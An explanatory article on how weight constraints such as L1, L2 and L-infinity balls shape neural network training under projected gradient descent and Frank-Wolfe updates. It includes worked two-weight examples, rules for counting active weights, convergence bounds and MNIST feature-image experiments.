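# How constraints on neural network weights affect learned features, active weights, inspection and generalisation

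## Weights, constraints and what counts as an active weight

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A weight can usually take any value, but in constrained training the designer chooses a set of permitted values, called the feasible region, and the training procedure keeps the weights inside it. Such limits can stop weights from growing very large or hold most of them at zero, and some researchers hope that they also make a network easier to inspect or more accurate on new data. Every limit needs an update rule that keeps the weights within it, so it can be hard to tell whether a change in the trained network comes from the limit or from the rule.

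### How a network learns

Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and an offset called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the sum. Its output is σ(w · x + b), where x holds the inputs, w the weights and b the bias. This is the notation of *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) without the layer indices. The most common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. A layer is a set of units with the same inputs, and the units' weight vectors are the rows of the layer's weight matrix W. Hidden layers are those that do not produce the final output.

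Many experiments on constrained weights use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels. A first-layer unit connected to every pixel has 784 weights, which a researcher can display as an image. Among inputs x of a given Euclidean length, the one in the same direction as the unit's weights w gives the largest w · x. The weights therefore show the pattern to which the unit responds most strongly, which is its learned feature. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, call hidden units feature detectors for this reason. Units in later layers respond to patterns in the outputs of earlier units, so their weights can't be viewed as images in the same way.

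The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, for instance by the squared difference. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, so each step moves the weights in the opposite direction: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

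The loss of a neural network is generally not convex (bowl-shaped). It can have many valleys, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the deepest one. If the loss were convex, any point with zero gradient would have the lowest possible loss.

Training error is the error on the examples used in training, and test error is the error on examples held back. A network overfits when its training error is low but its test error is high. *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks* (Qasim and Javed, 2026) illustrates this with points scattered around a quadratic curve. A straight line fits both the training and test points badly, and a quadratic fits both well, while a polynomial with too many terms follows the noise in the training points and misses the test points.

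### The regions

A norm measures the size of a weight vector, and a norm ball contains every vector whose size is at most a radius τ. The regions that matter most in this field are these:

- L1 ball: |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ| ≤ τ. In the plane it is a diamond with its corners on the axes.
- L2 ball: √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) ≤ τ. In the plane it is a disc.
- L-infinity ball, or hypercube: |wᵢ| ≤ τ for every weight. In the plane it is a square with sides parallel to the axes.
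- L0 set: at most K weights differ from zero. In the plane, with K = 1, it is the two axes, a cross of unlimited length.
- Simplex: every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = τ. In the plane it is the segment from (τ, 0) to (0, τ). A variant with "≤ τ" fills in the triangle between that segment and the origin.
- Spectral-norm ball: ‖Wx‖₂ ≤ τ‖x‖₂ for every input x, where ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length. A two-by-two matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and the ball contains the matrices whose ellipse fits inside a disc of radius τ.

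The vector (0.6, 0.6) has an L1 norm of 1.2, an L2 norm of about 0.85 and an L-infinity norm of 0.6, so at radius 1 it lies outside the L1 diamond but inside the L2 disc and the L-infinity square. The vector (1, 0) lies on the edge of all three. An L1 limit therefore leaves less room to spread the same length over several weights.

*Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the spectral norm as the matrix analogue of the L-infinity norm. A matrix stretches inputs along perpendicular directions by factors called singular values. The spectral norm is the largest of these factors, much as the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute weight. Bounding the spectral norm limits how much the matrix can stretch an input, but doesn't directly control how many of its entries are zero.

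Unlike the other sets, the L0 set is not convex. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have one nonzero weight, but the point halfway between them has two. One convex substitute is the K-sparse polytope, the intersection of a hypercube of radius τ and an L1 ball of radius Kτ (Pokutta, Spiegel and Zimmer, 2020, *Deep Neural Network Training with Frank-Wolfe*). Its corners have exactly K nonzero weights, each equal to τ or −τ, but its other points may have no zeros.

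An L1 ball and a hypercube with the same radius τ differ in size. The L1 ball is 2τ across at its widest, whatever the number of weights, while the hypercube is 2τ√n across for n weights, or 56τ for 784 weights. An experiment that gave both the same radius would therefore vary size as well as shape. Pokutta and colleagues instead set each region's width to a chosen multiple of the expected length of the layer's random starting weights.

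### Units, layers and whole networks

The same formula has different effects depending on which weights it covers. Hinton and colleagues limit each hidden unit separately. In their MNIST runs, they scale a unit's incoming weight vector back down if an update takes its squared length above 15. Pokutta and colleagues place separate limits on the weights and on the biases of each layer. The spectral norm also applies to a layer, since it is a property of a matrix. *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs* (2025) uses a radius of √(outputs/inputs), so how much a layer may stretch its input depends on the layer's shape.

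A layer can exceed a limit that each of its units satisfies. Suppose 100 units all have the same incoming weight vector, of length 1. Each satisfies a per-unit limit of 1, but the layer stretches an input along that vector by a factor of 10, because a vector with 100 equal entries is 10 times as long as the size of each entry. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) limits some of its matrices at both levels, with one limit on the spectral norm of the whole matrix and another on the length of each row.

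*Uniform Sampling from High-dimensional Spectral Norm Balls* (2026) describes a norm for a whole network, which is the largest of the layers' spectral norms after each is multiplied by a chosen positive factor. Limiting this norm is equivalent to limiting each layer's spectral norm separately. A single limit on the L1 norm of all the network's weights would instead let one layer's weights grow if another's shrank.

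### Constraints and penalties

A penalty discourages large weights without forbidding them. Let L(w) be the loss and R(w) the size of the weights. The constrained problem is to minimise L(w) subject to R(w) ≤ τ, where τ is the largest size allowed. The penalised problem is to minimise L(w) + λR(w) over all w, where λ sets how heavily size counts relative to loss. The size that results from a given λ is known only after training.

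The most familiar penalty is the squared L2 norm. Its gradient is 2w, so the gradient step becomes w ← (1 − 2ηλ)w − η∇L(w). The factor (1 − 2ηλ) shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which is called weight decay. The L2 penalty and weight decay differ in optimisers with momentum, which step along a running average of past gradients. Franke, Koehler and colleagues point out in *Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization* (2023) that the penalty's gradients accumulate in this average, while decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights in a separate operation.

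For convex problems a constraint and a penalty can lead to the same solution. Let w* be the constrained solution, lying on the edge of the region. No small permitted move from w* can lower the loss, so the direction of falling loss must point straight out of the region:

−∇L(w*) = λ*∇R(w*), with λ* ≥ 0.

The number λ* is the Lagrange multiplier. Rearranging gives ∇L(w*) + λ*∇R(w*) = 0, so the penalised objective L + λ*R has zero gradient at w*. If L and R are both convex, so is that objective, and any point with zero gradient minimises it. So w* also solves the penalised problem with coefficient λ*. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give this proof for differentiable functions, assuming that a multiplier exists.

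*Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning* (2010) gives the argument in the other direction, which is shorter. Suppose τ is set to the size R of the weights at a minimum of the penalised objective. If other weights within that limit had a lower loss, they would also have a lower penalised objective, which contradicts the minimum. This argument does not use convexity, so even for a neural network, a true minimum of the penalised problem solves some constrained problem. The converse can fail, because a limit may have a solution that no penalty coefficient produces.

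Ramirez and colleagues show the failure with one variable. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε = 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, about 0.52. The penalised objective cos x + c sin x is concave on this interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. For c above 1 it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos x larger than necessary. Setting c to the correct Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58, gives π/2.

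It is less clear how much this matters for a real network. Franke and colleagues show that a suitable limit and an L2 penalty share candidate solutions (points that pass the gradient test above), but training may take different paths and stop at different candidates. Ramirez and colleagues also trained a small MNIST network with a penalty on the share of weights in use, aiming for at most 50%. Coefficients of 0.001 and 1 gave 84.5% and 25.3%, and five more training runs were needed to reach 50.5%, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point. In that case a workable coefficient existed, but finding it took repeated training.

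In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes every norm of those weights but leaves the network's function unchanged. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) uses this kind of rescaling to show that, in a network with one hidden layer, an L2 penalty on both layers is equivalent to an L2 limit on each hidden unit together with an L1 penalty on the output weights. For a unit with incoming weights u and one outgoing weight v, the rescaling that minimises the penalty ½(‖u‖₂² + v²) reduces it to ‖u‖₂|v|. Fixing the length of u at 1 leaves |v|, which is an L1 term.

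Hinton and colleagues preferred a limit because it kept the weights from growing very large, however large the update. This let them start with a very high learning rate and search more of the weight space. When a limit is used this way, any benefit comes partly from the larger steps.

### Binding and slack limits

The loss (w − 3)² for a single weight w is lowest at w = 3. Under the limit w² ≤ 1, the best permitted value is w = 1. This limit is binding because the weight is at the boundary and would move to 3 without the limit. The multiplier is 2, and minimising (w − 3)² + 2w² also gives w = 1. Under the looser limit w² ≤ 25, the best value is w = 3, so the limit is slack and the multiplier is 0.

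Multipliers can therefore be used to track constraints during training. Franke and colleagues give each weight matrix its own multiplier, which rises while the matrix exceeds its limit and falls, to a minimum of zero, while the matrix is within the limit. They expect noise from small batches to prevent the matrix from settling exactly at its limit.

A slack limit can still affect the solution when the loss has several local minima. If a shallow minimum lies inside the allowed region and a deeper one lies outside, the constrained solution may be well away from the region's edge, with a multiplier of zero, yet removing the limit would change the solution. A limit that the weights reached only early in training may also have steered them towards a different minimum.

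Mistaking a slack limit for a binding one leads to wrong explanations. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) reports wide residual networks, a type of image classifier, that ended up with far fewer weights in use than their limit allowed. An L2 penalty in the same objective caused this. Each weight had a gate that could switch it off, and switching gates off was an easy way to reduce the penalty. Once the researchers stopped applying the penalty to the gates, the networks settled at the intended share of weights in use.

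### Four ways to count active weights

Reports on constrained networks often give the number of active weights, but they define "active" differently. The strictest definition of inactivity, used in an L0 constraint, is that the weight or its gate is exactly zero. Ordinary gradient descent seldom leaves a weight at exactly zero, so a second rule treats a weight as active if its absolute value exceeds a small threshold. Under a third rule, which Pokutta and colleagues apply to their MNIST networks, a weight is active if its absolute value is at least that of its random starting value. Under a fourth, a weight is active if setting it to zero, with the others unchanged, changes the loss.

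The table applies all four to an invented unit that adds up five weighted inputs and has no bias. Its one training example has inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 and a correct output of 1.4. The threshold is 0.01, and a change in squared error counts if it exceeds 0.001.

| Weight | Input | Starting value | Trained value | Nonzero | Above threshold | At least starting value | Removal changes loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
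| A | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | yes | yes | no | no |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.004 | yes | no | no | no |
| E | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | no | no | no | no |
| Active weights | | | | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Weight B supplies more than a third of the output, and removing it raises the squared error from almost zero to about 0.25, but the starting-value rule classes it as inactive because it began at 0.80. The threshold rule classes weight C as active because it is well above the threshold, but C has no effect on the output because its input is always zero, as happens with a pixel that is black in every image. Removing D lowers the error very slightly, so a removal test with no tolerance would count three active weights, the same number as the threshold rule but not the same weights.

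Rescaling a ReLU unit can also change the threshold and starting-value counts without changing the function the network computes. It does not affect the nonzero count or the removal test. However, the removal test has a different weakness, because weights can offset one another. If two weights of 1 and −1 receive identical inputs, removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both does not.

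## How a region's shape moves weights during training

The shape of a feasible region determines which permitted weights have the lowest loss. Under some update rules, it also changes the direction of every training step. An example with two weights shows both effects.

### One target and three balls

The loss L(w) = ½[(w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 1)²] is half the squared distance from the weights to the target (3, 1). Without a limit, the best weights are (3, 1). If the weights must stay inside an L1, L2 or L-infinity norm ball of radius 2, they cannot reach the target, whose norms are 4, about 3.16 and 3 respectively. Because the loss increases with distance from the target, the best permitted weights are the point of the ball nearest the target. Replacing a point outside a region with the nearest point inside it is called projection.

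In the L2 disc, the nearest point lies on the line from the centre to the target. The target's length is √10, so multiplying both weights by 2/√10, or about 0.63, gives (1.90, 0.63) and keeps their ratio at three to one.

The L-infinity square limits each weight separately, and the loss has a separate term for each weight, so the two weights can be optimised independently. Within the square, the loss is lowest at (2, 1), where w₁ is at its limit of 2 and w₂ is at its target of 1.

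In the L1 diamond, the absolute values of the two weights can sum to at most 2. Let μ be the Lagrange multiplier for this limit, so we minimise L(w) + μ(|w₁| + |w₂|). For a positive weight w with target d, the derivative is w − d + μ, which is zero at w = d − μ. If d is smaller than μ, the derivative is positive for every w above zero, so the best value is w = 0. The same holds for negative targets with the signs reversed. Each weight therefore moves from its target towards zero by μ, stopping if it reaches zero, which is called soft-thresholding. With targets 3 and 1, (3 − μ) + (1 − μ) = 2, so μ = 1 and the weights are (2, 0).

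*Accelerated Projected Gradient Method for Linear Inverse Problems with Sparsity Constraints* (2007) proves that projection onto an L1 ball takes this form whenever the starting point is outside the ball. *PARNES* (2009) gives a formula for the threshold μ when projecting a vector d. The threshold is μ = (S − τ)/k, where τ is the ball's radius, S is the sum of the k largest absolute values of the entries of d, and k is the largest number for which μ does not exceed the k-th largest absolute value.

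The L2 projection multiplies every weight by the same positive factor, while the L1 projection subtracts the same amount from every weight's absolute value. Only the subtraction can bring a small weight to exactly zero.

### Corners and rotation

Rotating the target by 45 degrees about the origin moves it from (3, 1) to about (1.41, 2.83) without changing its length. The L2 answer rotates with it, to (0.89, 1.79), but the L1 and L-infinity answers do not. For the L1 ball, the threshold is now (1.41 + 2.83 − 2)/2, or about 1.12, and the answer is (0.29, 1.71), in which neither coordinate is zero. The L-infinity answer becomes (1.41, 2), because rotating the old answer, (2, 1), would give (0.71, 2.12), which is outside the square.

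The L1 corner (2, 0) is the nearest permitted point for every target (a, b) with a − 2 ≥ |b|. These targets fill a 90-degree wedge that starts at the corner. The wedges at the four corners together cover everything outside the diamond except a strip about 2.83 wide beside each edge. The nearest permitted point to a distant target is therefore almost always a corner, where one weight has the whole permitted total and the other is zero.

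The original target (3, 1) is exactly on the border of a wedge. Lowering it to (3, 0.9) still gives (2, 0), but raising it to (3, 1.2) gives (1.9, 0.1). The rotated target falls in one of the strips, which is why neither of the resulting weights is zero.

On the L2 circle, each boundary point is the answer only for targets on a single ray from the centre. Each corner of the L-infinity square is the answer for a whole wedge of targets. However, a corner produces a zero weight only if it lies on an axis, and the square's corners don't. At (2, 2), for example, both weights are as large as the limit allows.

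Each axis stands for one weight, and in the first layer of an image classifier each weight multiplies the value of one pixel. Rotating the inputs and the weights together leaves w · x and the L2 norm unchanged but generally changes the L1 norm. An L1 limit therefore favours features that use few pixels, while an L2 limit does not.

A network's loss is not a squared distance, so its constrained minimum is generally not the projection of its unconstrained minimum, but the wedges still describe the gradient at the solution. The corner (2, 0) passes the gradient test for a constrained minimum whenever the downhill direction −∇L has a w₁ component at least as large as the absolute value of its w₂ component. A point on the circle passes only if the downhill direction points straight outwards or the gradient is zero.

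### Projected gradient descent

The most direct way to train inside a region is to take ordinary gradient steps and correct them. Each step of projected gradient descent has three parts:

1. Estimate the gradient g from a batch of examples.
2. Take an ordinary step to u = w − ηg, where η is the learning rate.
3. Keep u if it lies inside the region. Otherwise, replace it with its projection.

For a point u outside a region of radius τ, the projections are as follows:

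- L2 ball: multiply u by τ/‖u‖₂.
- L-infinity ball: clip every weight to the range from −τ to τ.
- L1 ball: soft-threshold u, with μ chosen so that the absolute values sum to τ.
- K-sparse polytope: soft-threshold u and then clip it, using the smallest μ ≥ 0 that brings the sum of absolute values down to Kτ or less.

With τ = 1 and K = 2, projecting onto the K-sparse polytope turns (3, 2, 1) into (1, 1, 0), which has two nonzero weights, and (3, 1.5, 1) into (1, 0.75, 0.25), which has three. By contrast, projecting onto the L0 set keeps the K largest weights unchanged and sets the rest to zero, as *Linear Inverse Problems with Norm and Sparsity Constraints* (2015) explains. This is called hard thresholding. With K = 1, it turns (3, 1) into (3, 0) and the rotated target into (0, 2.83), so it produces a zero in both cases.

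Under projected gradient descent, the region's shape has no effect until a step crosses the boundary. Suppose training on the two-weight loss starts from (0.5, 0.5) with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient there is (−2.5, −0.5), so the first step leads to (0.75, 0.55). That point lies inside all three balls of radius 2, so none of the runs projects the weights, and all three are still identical after this step.

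### The Frank-Wolfe algorithm

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method in 1956 that uses the region at every step and needs no projection. It relies on a routine called a linear minimisation oracle, which takes a gradient g and returns the point v of the region with the smallest g · v. This is the point lying furthest in the downhill direction. Pokutta and colleagues trained their networks with a stochastic version, which works like this:

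1. Estimate the gradient g from a batch of examples. The version with momentum uses a running average of past estimates.
2. Obtain the oracle's point v for this gradient.
3. Move part of the way towards it: w ← (1 − γ)w + γv, where the step size γ is between 0 and 1.

The new weights lie on the line between two permitted points, so they stay in the region if it is convex. This argument holds for the K-sparse polytope but not for the L0 set, which isn't convex.

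The oracle's answers have simple formulas, which Pokutta and colleagues list for all four convex regions:

| Region | Oracle's point |
|---|---|
| L1 ball | −τ · sign(gᵢ) for the weight with the largest absolute gradient, 0 for all others |
| L2 ball | −τg/‖g‖₂ |
| L-infinity ball | −τ · sign(gᵢ) for every weight |
| K-sparse polytope | −τ · sign(gᵢ) for the K weights with the largest absolute gradients, 0 for all others |

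Minimising g · v over the L1 ball puts the whole radius on the weight with the largest absolute gradient, because each unit of magnitude given to a weight lowers g · v by that weight's absolute gradient. The L-infinity ball limits each weight separately, so every weight goes to its limit. The K-sparse polytope lies between the two, and becomes the L1 ball when K = 1 and the L-infinity ball, a hypercube, when K equals the number of weights.

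Pokutta and colleagues also describe the K-norm ball, the smallest convex set that contains both an L1 ball of radius τ and a hypercube of radius τ/K. Comparing the best corner of each shape shows that the oracle moves a single weight if the largest absolute gradient exceeds 1/K of the sum of all absolute gradients, and moves every weight otherwise.

The table below shows one Frank-Wolfe step with γ = 0.1 from (0.5, 0.5), using the original target (3, 1) and a radius of 2.

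| Region | Oracle's point | Weights after the step |
|---|---|---|
| L1 ball | (2, 0) | (0.65, 0.45) |
| L2 ball | (1.96, 0.39) | (0.65, 0.49) |
| L-infinity ball | (2, 2) | (0.65, 0.65) |

All three steps first multiply the weights by 0.9, giving (0.45, 0.45), and then add a tenth of the oracle's point. In the L1 ball, the step adds only to w₁, so w₂ shrinks. In the L-infinity ball, both weights rise equally, even though the gradient for w₁ is five times as large. The L2 step adds (0.196, 0.039), which has the same five-to-one ratio as the gradient. But the shrinkage, which has the same form as weight decay, subtracts 0.05 from each weight, so w₂ falls slightly even though the gradient alone would raise it.

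Woodstock (2025), in *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection*, shows that projecting a very long downhill vector onto any closed, bounded convex set closely approximates the oracle's point. For example, multiplying the downhill direction (2.5, 0.5) by 100 gives (250, 50), and projecting that onto the three balls gives the oracle's points in the table. A target that far away almost always falls in one of the L1 ball's wedges. Projected gradient descent with an enormous learning rate would therefore land close to the oracle's point, which a Frank-Wolfe step with γ = 1 reaches exactly.

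Researchers often justify Frank-Wolfe methods by the computation they save in using linear minimization instead of projection, and this saving depends on the region. Combettes and Pokutta (2021), in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets*, timed both operations on random vectors. For the L1 ball, they found linear minimization about 100 times as fast as projection when the vectors were long. For the L2 and L-infinity balls, they found no significant advantage, since both operations have simple formulas. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to choose Frank-Wolfe for those two regions.

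### The effect of a limit that the weights never reach

The two update rules can behave very differently even when the limit doesn't restrict the solution. If the radius is 200 instead of 2, the target (3, 1) is well inside every ball, and projected gradient descent follows the same path as training without a limit.

A Frank-Wolfe step with γ = 0.1 would be far too long in such a large region. Pokutta and colleagues offer two remedies. One divides the learning rate by the region's diameter, and the other chooses γ so that the step is as long as an ordinary gradient step. With the latter rule and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step from (0.5, 0.5) has a length of about 0.25 in every region:

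| Update | Weights after the step |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, any of the three balls | (0.75, 0.55) |
| Frank-Wolfe, L1 ball | (0.75, 0.50) |
| Frank-Wolfe, L2 ball | (0.75, 0.55) |
| Frank-Wolfe, L-infinity ball | (0.68, 0.68) |

γ is now so small that the step barely shrinks the weights and mostly moves them in the direction of the oracle's point. Only the L2 version still resembles ordinary gradient descent. In the L1 ball, the step changes almost only the weight with the largest gradient, and in the L-infinity ball it changes every weight by the same amount.

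On this loss all of these updates eventually approach (3, 1), but on a neural network's loss different paths can end at different minima. So if networks trained with Frank-Wolfe in different regions learn different features, the oracle may be the cause even where no limit is binding. Pokutta and colleagues note that a region's influence on features goes beyond keeping the weights small, and that the oracle's output affects each update. Training with both rules in the same region would help to separate the oracle's effect from that of the limits.

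The difference is clearest for weights that receive no gradient. If a pixel is black in every training image, its input is always zero, and so is the gradient for its weight. While the weights are inside the region, projected gradient descent leaves that weight at its random starting value. Frank-Wolfe in an L1 or L2 ball shrinks it at every step. In the L-infinity ball, every permitted value of this weight is equally good for the oracle. Pokutta and colleagues suggest choosing at random among the tied corners, which would push the weight randomly in both directions. They point out that this also makes it possible to train a hypercube-constrained layer from all-zero weights.

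### When a weight becomes exactly zero

In an L1 ball, a Frank-Wolfe step multiplies every weight that the oracle didn't select by 1 − γ. For any γ below 1 that factor is positive, so in exact arithmetic a nonzero weight can shrink indefinitely without becoming zero. L1 projection instead subtracts from the weights' magnitudes, so it can make a weight exactly zero.

If the target is instead (3, 0.5), the best point in the L1 ball of radius 2 is still (2, 0), but the two methods move w₂ towards zero differently. Both start from (0.5, 0.5). Projected gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches the boundary at the fifth step. The projection then lowers w₂ at each step until it becomes exactly zero at the sixteenth, and it stays there. Frank-Wolfe with γ = 0.1 selects w₁ at every step. After 16 steps w₂ is still about 0.09, and it takes 59 steps to fall below 0.001.

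Projection doesn't always produce a zero so quickly. With the target (3, 1), which is on the border of the wedge, projected gradient descent at the same learning rate also eventually multiplies w₂ by 0.9 at each step. With small steps, w₂ reaches zero in a finite number of steps only if the target is inside the wedge. The form of the update also matters. Barlaud (2023), in *Near-Linear Time Projection onto the ℓ1,∞ Ball; Application to Sparse Neural Networks*, writes projected gradient descent as an average of the projected point and the previous weights. If the average includes any share of the previous weights, a weight that the projection sets to zero only shrinks.

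Frank-Wolfe nevertheless has a reputation for sparse solutions. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (Braun, Carderera and colleagues, 2022) explains that most versions build the solution as a weighted average of corners and add at most one corner per step. In an L1 ball each corner has one nonzero weight, so a run that starts at a corner has at most t + 1 nonzero weights after t steps. A network with random starting weights loses this advantage, because a shrinking copy of the starting vector remains in the average. The bound also becomes useless in a long run. For example, one pass through MNIST in batches of 64 takes 938 steps, more than the 784 weights of a fully connected first-layer unit.

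The choice of counting rule therefore matters. Under the rule that compares each weight with its starting value, one Frank-Wolfe step in an L1 ball makes every nonzero weight except the selected one count as inactive. In the worked step above, w₂ fell from 0.50 to 0.45 and would count as inactive, although it still made up about 40% of the L1 norm.

Grigas, Lobos and Vermeersch (2019), in *Stochastic In-Face Frank-Wolfe Methods...*, instead used a threshold, treating any weight below 0.001 as zero. In two layers of an MNIST network, they constrained each unit's incoming weights to a separate L1 ball. After training with Frank-Wolfe steps, an average of 7.3% of a unit's incoming weights were above the threshold in the first of these layers and 0.7% in the second. After training with unconstrained stochastic gradient descent, the averages were about 97% and 98%.

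The small weights in the constrained network contributed little to its accuracy. Keeping only the largest 5% of weights in these layers lowered test accuracy from 96.5% to 94.5% in the constrained network and from 98.3% to 81.1% in the unconstrained one. But the networks also differed in their update rules and starting weights. Grigas and colleagues started each unit in the constrained layers with at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight, which suggests that many other weights began at zero. A weight that starts at zero stays there until the oracle selects it, so some of the sparsity may have been present from the beginning.

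Some variants of Frank-Wolfe can produce new zeros by taking away steps, which move the weights away from a bad corner instead of towards a good one. From (1.5, 0.5), on the edge of the L1 ball of radius 2, moving away from (0, 2) as far as the region allows leads to (2, 0). Grigas and colleagues tested a version with such steps, giving it half as many iterations because each one used two gradient estimates. Although this version can reach exact zero, it left 10.1% and 1.6% of incoming weights above the threshold in the same two layers, slightly more than the plain version.

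### What the convergence guarantee covers

Frank-Wolfe with a fixed step size may not converge. In the L-infinity ball with the target (3, 1), the best value for w₂ is 1, but the oracle always moves w₂ towards 2 or −2. With γ = 0.1, w₂ eventually keeps moving within the range 0.7 to 1.1. A convergence guarantee therefore needs smaller steps and a measure of how far the weights are from a solution.

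The usual measure is the Frank-Wolfe gap, which is the largest value of −∇L(w) · (v − w) over all points v in the region. It estimates how much the loss could fall if the current slope continued all the way to the oracle's point. In the L1 ball of radius 2, with the original target, the gap is 2.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.5 at (0.5, 0.5) and zero at the solution (2, 0). The gap is zero exactly at stationary points, where no permitted direction lowers the loss to first order. *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives* (Lacoste-Julien, 2016) proves that, with the full gradient, the smallest gap found so far shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t steps.

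Reddi, Sra and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Frank-Wolfe Methods for Nonconvex Optimization*, extended the guarantee to gradients estimated from batches. They assume that the region is convex and bounded, with diameter D. They also assume that no example's gradient is longer than G, and that the gradient of the overall loss changes by at most M times the distance moved. In one step with batch size b, the expected loss then falls by at least

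γ × gap − γGD/√b − γ²MD²/2.

The first term is the progress that the slope predicts. The second allows for noise in the gradient estimate, and the third for the slope changing along the way. Over T steps the total fall cannot exceed Δ, the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Adding up the steps with γ = 1/√T and b = T gives

average expected gap ≤ (Δ + GD + MD²/2)/√T.

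Since this is an average over the run, the guarantee applies to weights chosen at random from all the steps, not necessarily to the final weights. It also requires a lot of computation, because a run of T steps with T examples in each batch needs T² example gradients. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many steps and 16 times as many gradients.

Practical training doesn't meet these conditions. For their MNIST counts of active weights, Pokutta and colleagues used batches of 64 for ten passes through the data, or about 9,400 steps. For that many steps, the theorem would require about 9,400 examples in every batch. They also used momentum, which the theorem doesn't cover, and ReLU units, whose gradient jumps where their input crosses zero. The guarantee makes it plausible that the method works on neural networks, but it doesn't strictly apply to those runs.

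Later work has relaxed some of the conditions without improving the basic rate. Grigas and colleagues proved a similar bound for step sizes that adapt to the estimated gap. *Boosted Stochastic Frank-Wolfe for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) covers eight ways of estimating the gradient, including one with momentum, and also obtains a rate of 1/√t for general nonconvex losses. Reddi and colleagues left open whether their rates were the best possible and how the gap relates to the measure researchers use for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

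The region affects the bound only through its diameter D and its effect on Δ, G and M. For a unit with 784 weights, a hypercube has 28 times the diameter of an L1 ball of the same radius, which makes the MD² term 784 times as large. But two regions with the same diameter and constants have the same bound, even if one has corners on the axes and the other is a sphere. The gap can be zero at a good minimum or a poor one, and the theorem does not predict which stationary point training will approach or what features the network will have there.

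## Pictures and active-weight counts from networks trained on handwritten digits

In 2020 Pokutta, Spiegel and Zimmer trained networks on MNIST with Frank-Wolfe steps to show that the choice of region changes what a network learns. In one experiment they drew the weights of a very small classifier as images, and in the other they counted active weights in two larger networks. Results differed clearly between regions in both experiments, but the experimental settings suggest that the update rule, rather than the limit, caused much of the difference.

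### Ten images for each region

The classifier in the first experiment has no hidden layer. Each of its ten units, one per digit, connects to all 784 pixels, making 7,840 weights in total. The classifier chooses the digit whose unit has the highest output. Each unit's weights form a 28 by 28 image, where ink counts in favour of the digit at pixels with positive weights and against it at pixels with negative ones. Together, the ten images show all of the classifier's parameters except any biases.

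Pokutta and colleagues trained one such classifier with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and others with Frank-Wolfe in five regions: the L1, L2 and L-infinity balls, the K-sparse polytope and the L5 ball. The L5 ball limits the fifth root of the sum of the fifth powers of the weights' absolute values. In two dimensions it looks like a square with rounded corners. Its oracle moves each weight in proportion to the fourth root of that weight's gradient.

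| Training | Test accuracy | Correct test images, compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe, L2 ball | 92.17% | 2 more |
| SGD, no limit | 92.15% | – |
| Frank-Wolfe, L5 ball | 92.09% | 6 fewer |
| Frank-Wolfe, K-sparse polytope | 91.92% | 23 fewer |
| Frank-Wolfe, L-infinity ball | 90.07% | 208 fewer |
| Frank-Wolfe, L1 ball | 86.96% | 519 fewer |

Each accuracy comes from a single run. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 92% has a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points, not counting variation from the random starting weights. The top four rows are therefore too close to rank, but the gaps for the L-infinity and L1 balls are far larger than sampling error.

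The images vary much more than the accuracies, and their differences follow from the oracles. In the L1 ball, each step adds to a single weight, so individual pixels stand out from their neighbours. The K-sparse polytope spreads each addition over K pixels. In the L2 ball, the additions are proportional to the gradient, as in SGD, and build up smoother strokes. The L-infinity oracle gives every pixel an addition of the same size, whether or not the pixel matters to the digit, so weight spreads over the whole image.

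Pokutta and colleagues repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images with the same size and number of classes as MNIST. The pictures of the weights again depended on the region the weights were constrained to, so the effect isn't limited to digits. But they used the same update rule, so the results don't separate the rule's effect from the constraint's.

### How far training could move the L1 weights

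Pokutta and colleagues published enough of the L1 run's settings for a reader to calculate how close its weights could have come to the limit. The calculation below is not theirs. The L1 ball had a radius of 10,000 and so a diameter of 20,000. The step size γ was the learning rate of 0.3 divided by that diameter, or 0.000015. Ten passes through the data in batches of 64 take about 9,380 steps.

Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − γ = 0.999985 and changes one weight by a further 0.000015 × 10,000 = 0.15. A weight that the oracle never selects keeps about 87% of its starting value after 9,380 steps (0.999985^9,380 ≈ 0.87).

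The additions raise the L1 norm most if they all push their weights away from zero. Allowing for the shrinkage of earlier additions, they then contribute 10,000 × (1 − 0.87), or about 1,310 using the unrounded value for 0.87. This is 13% of the radius. In real training they would contribute less, because some additions cancel others.

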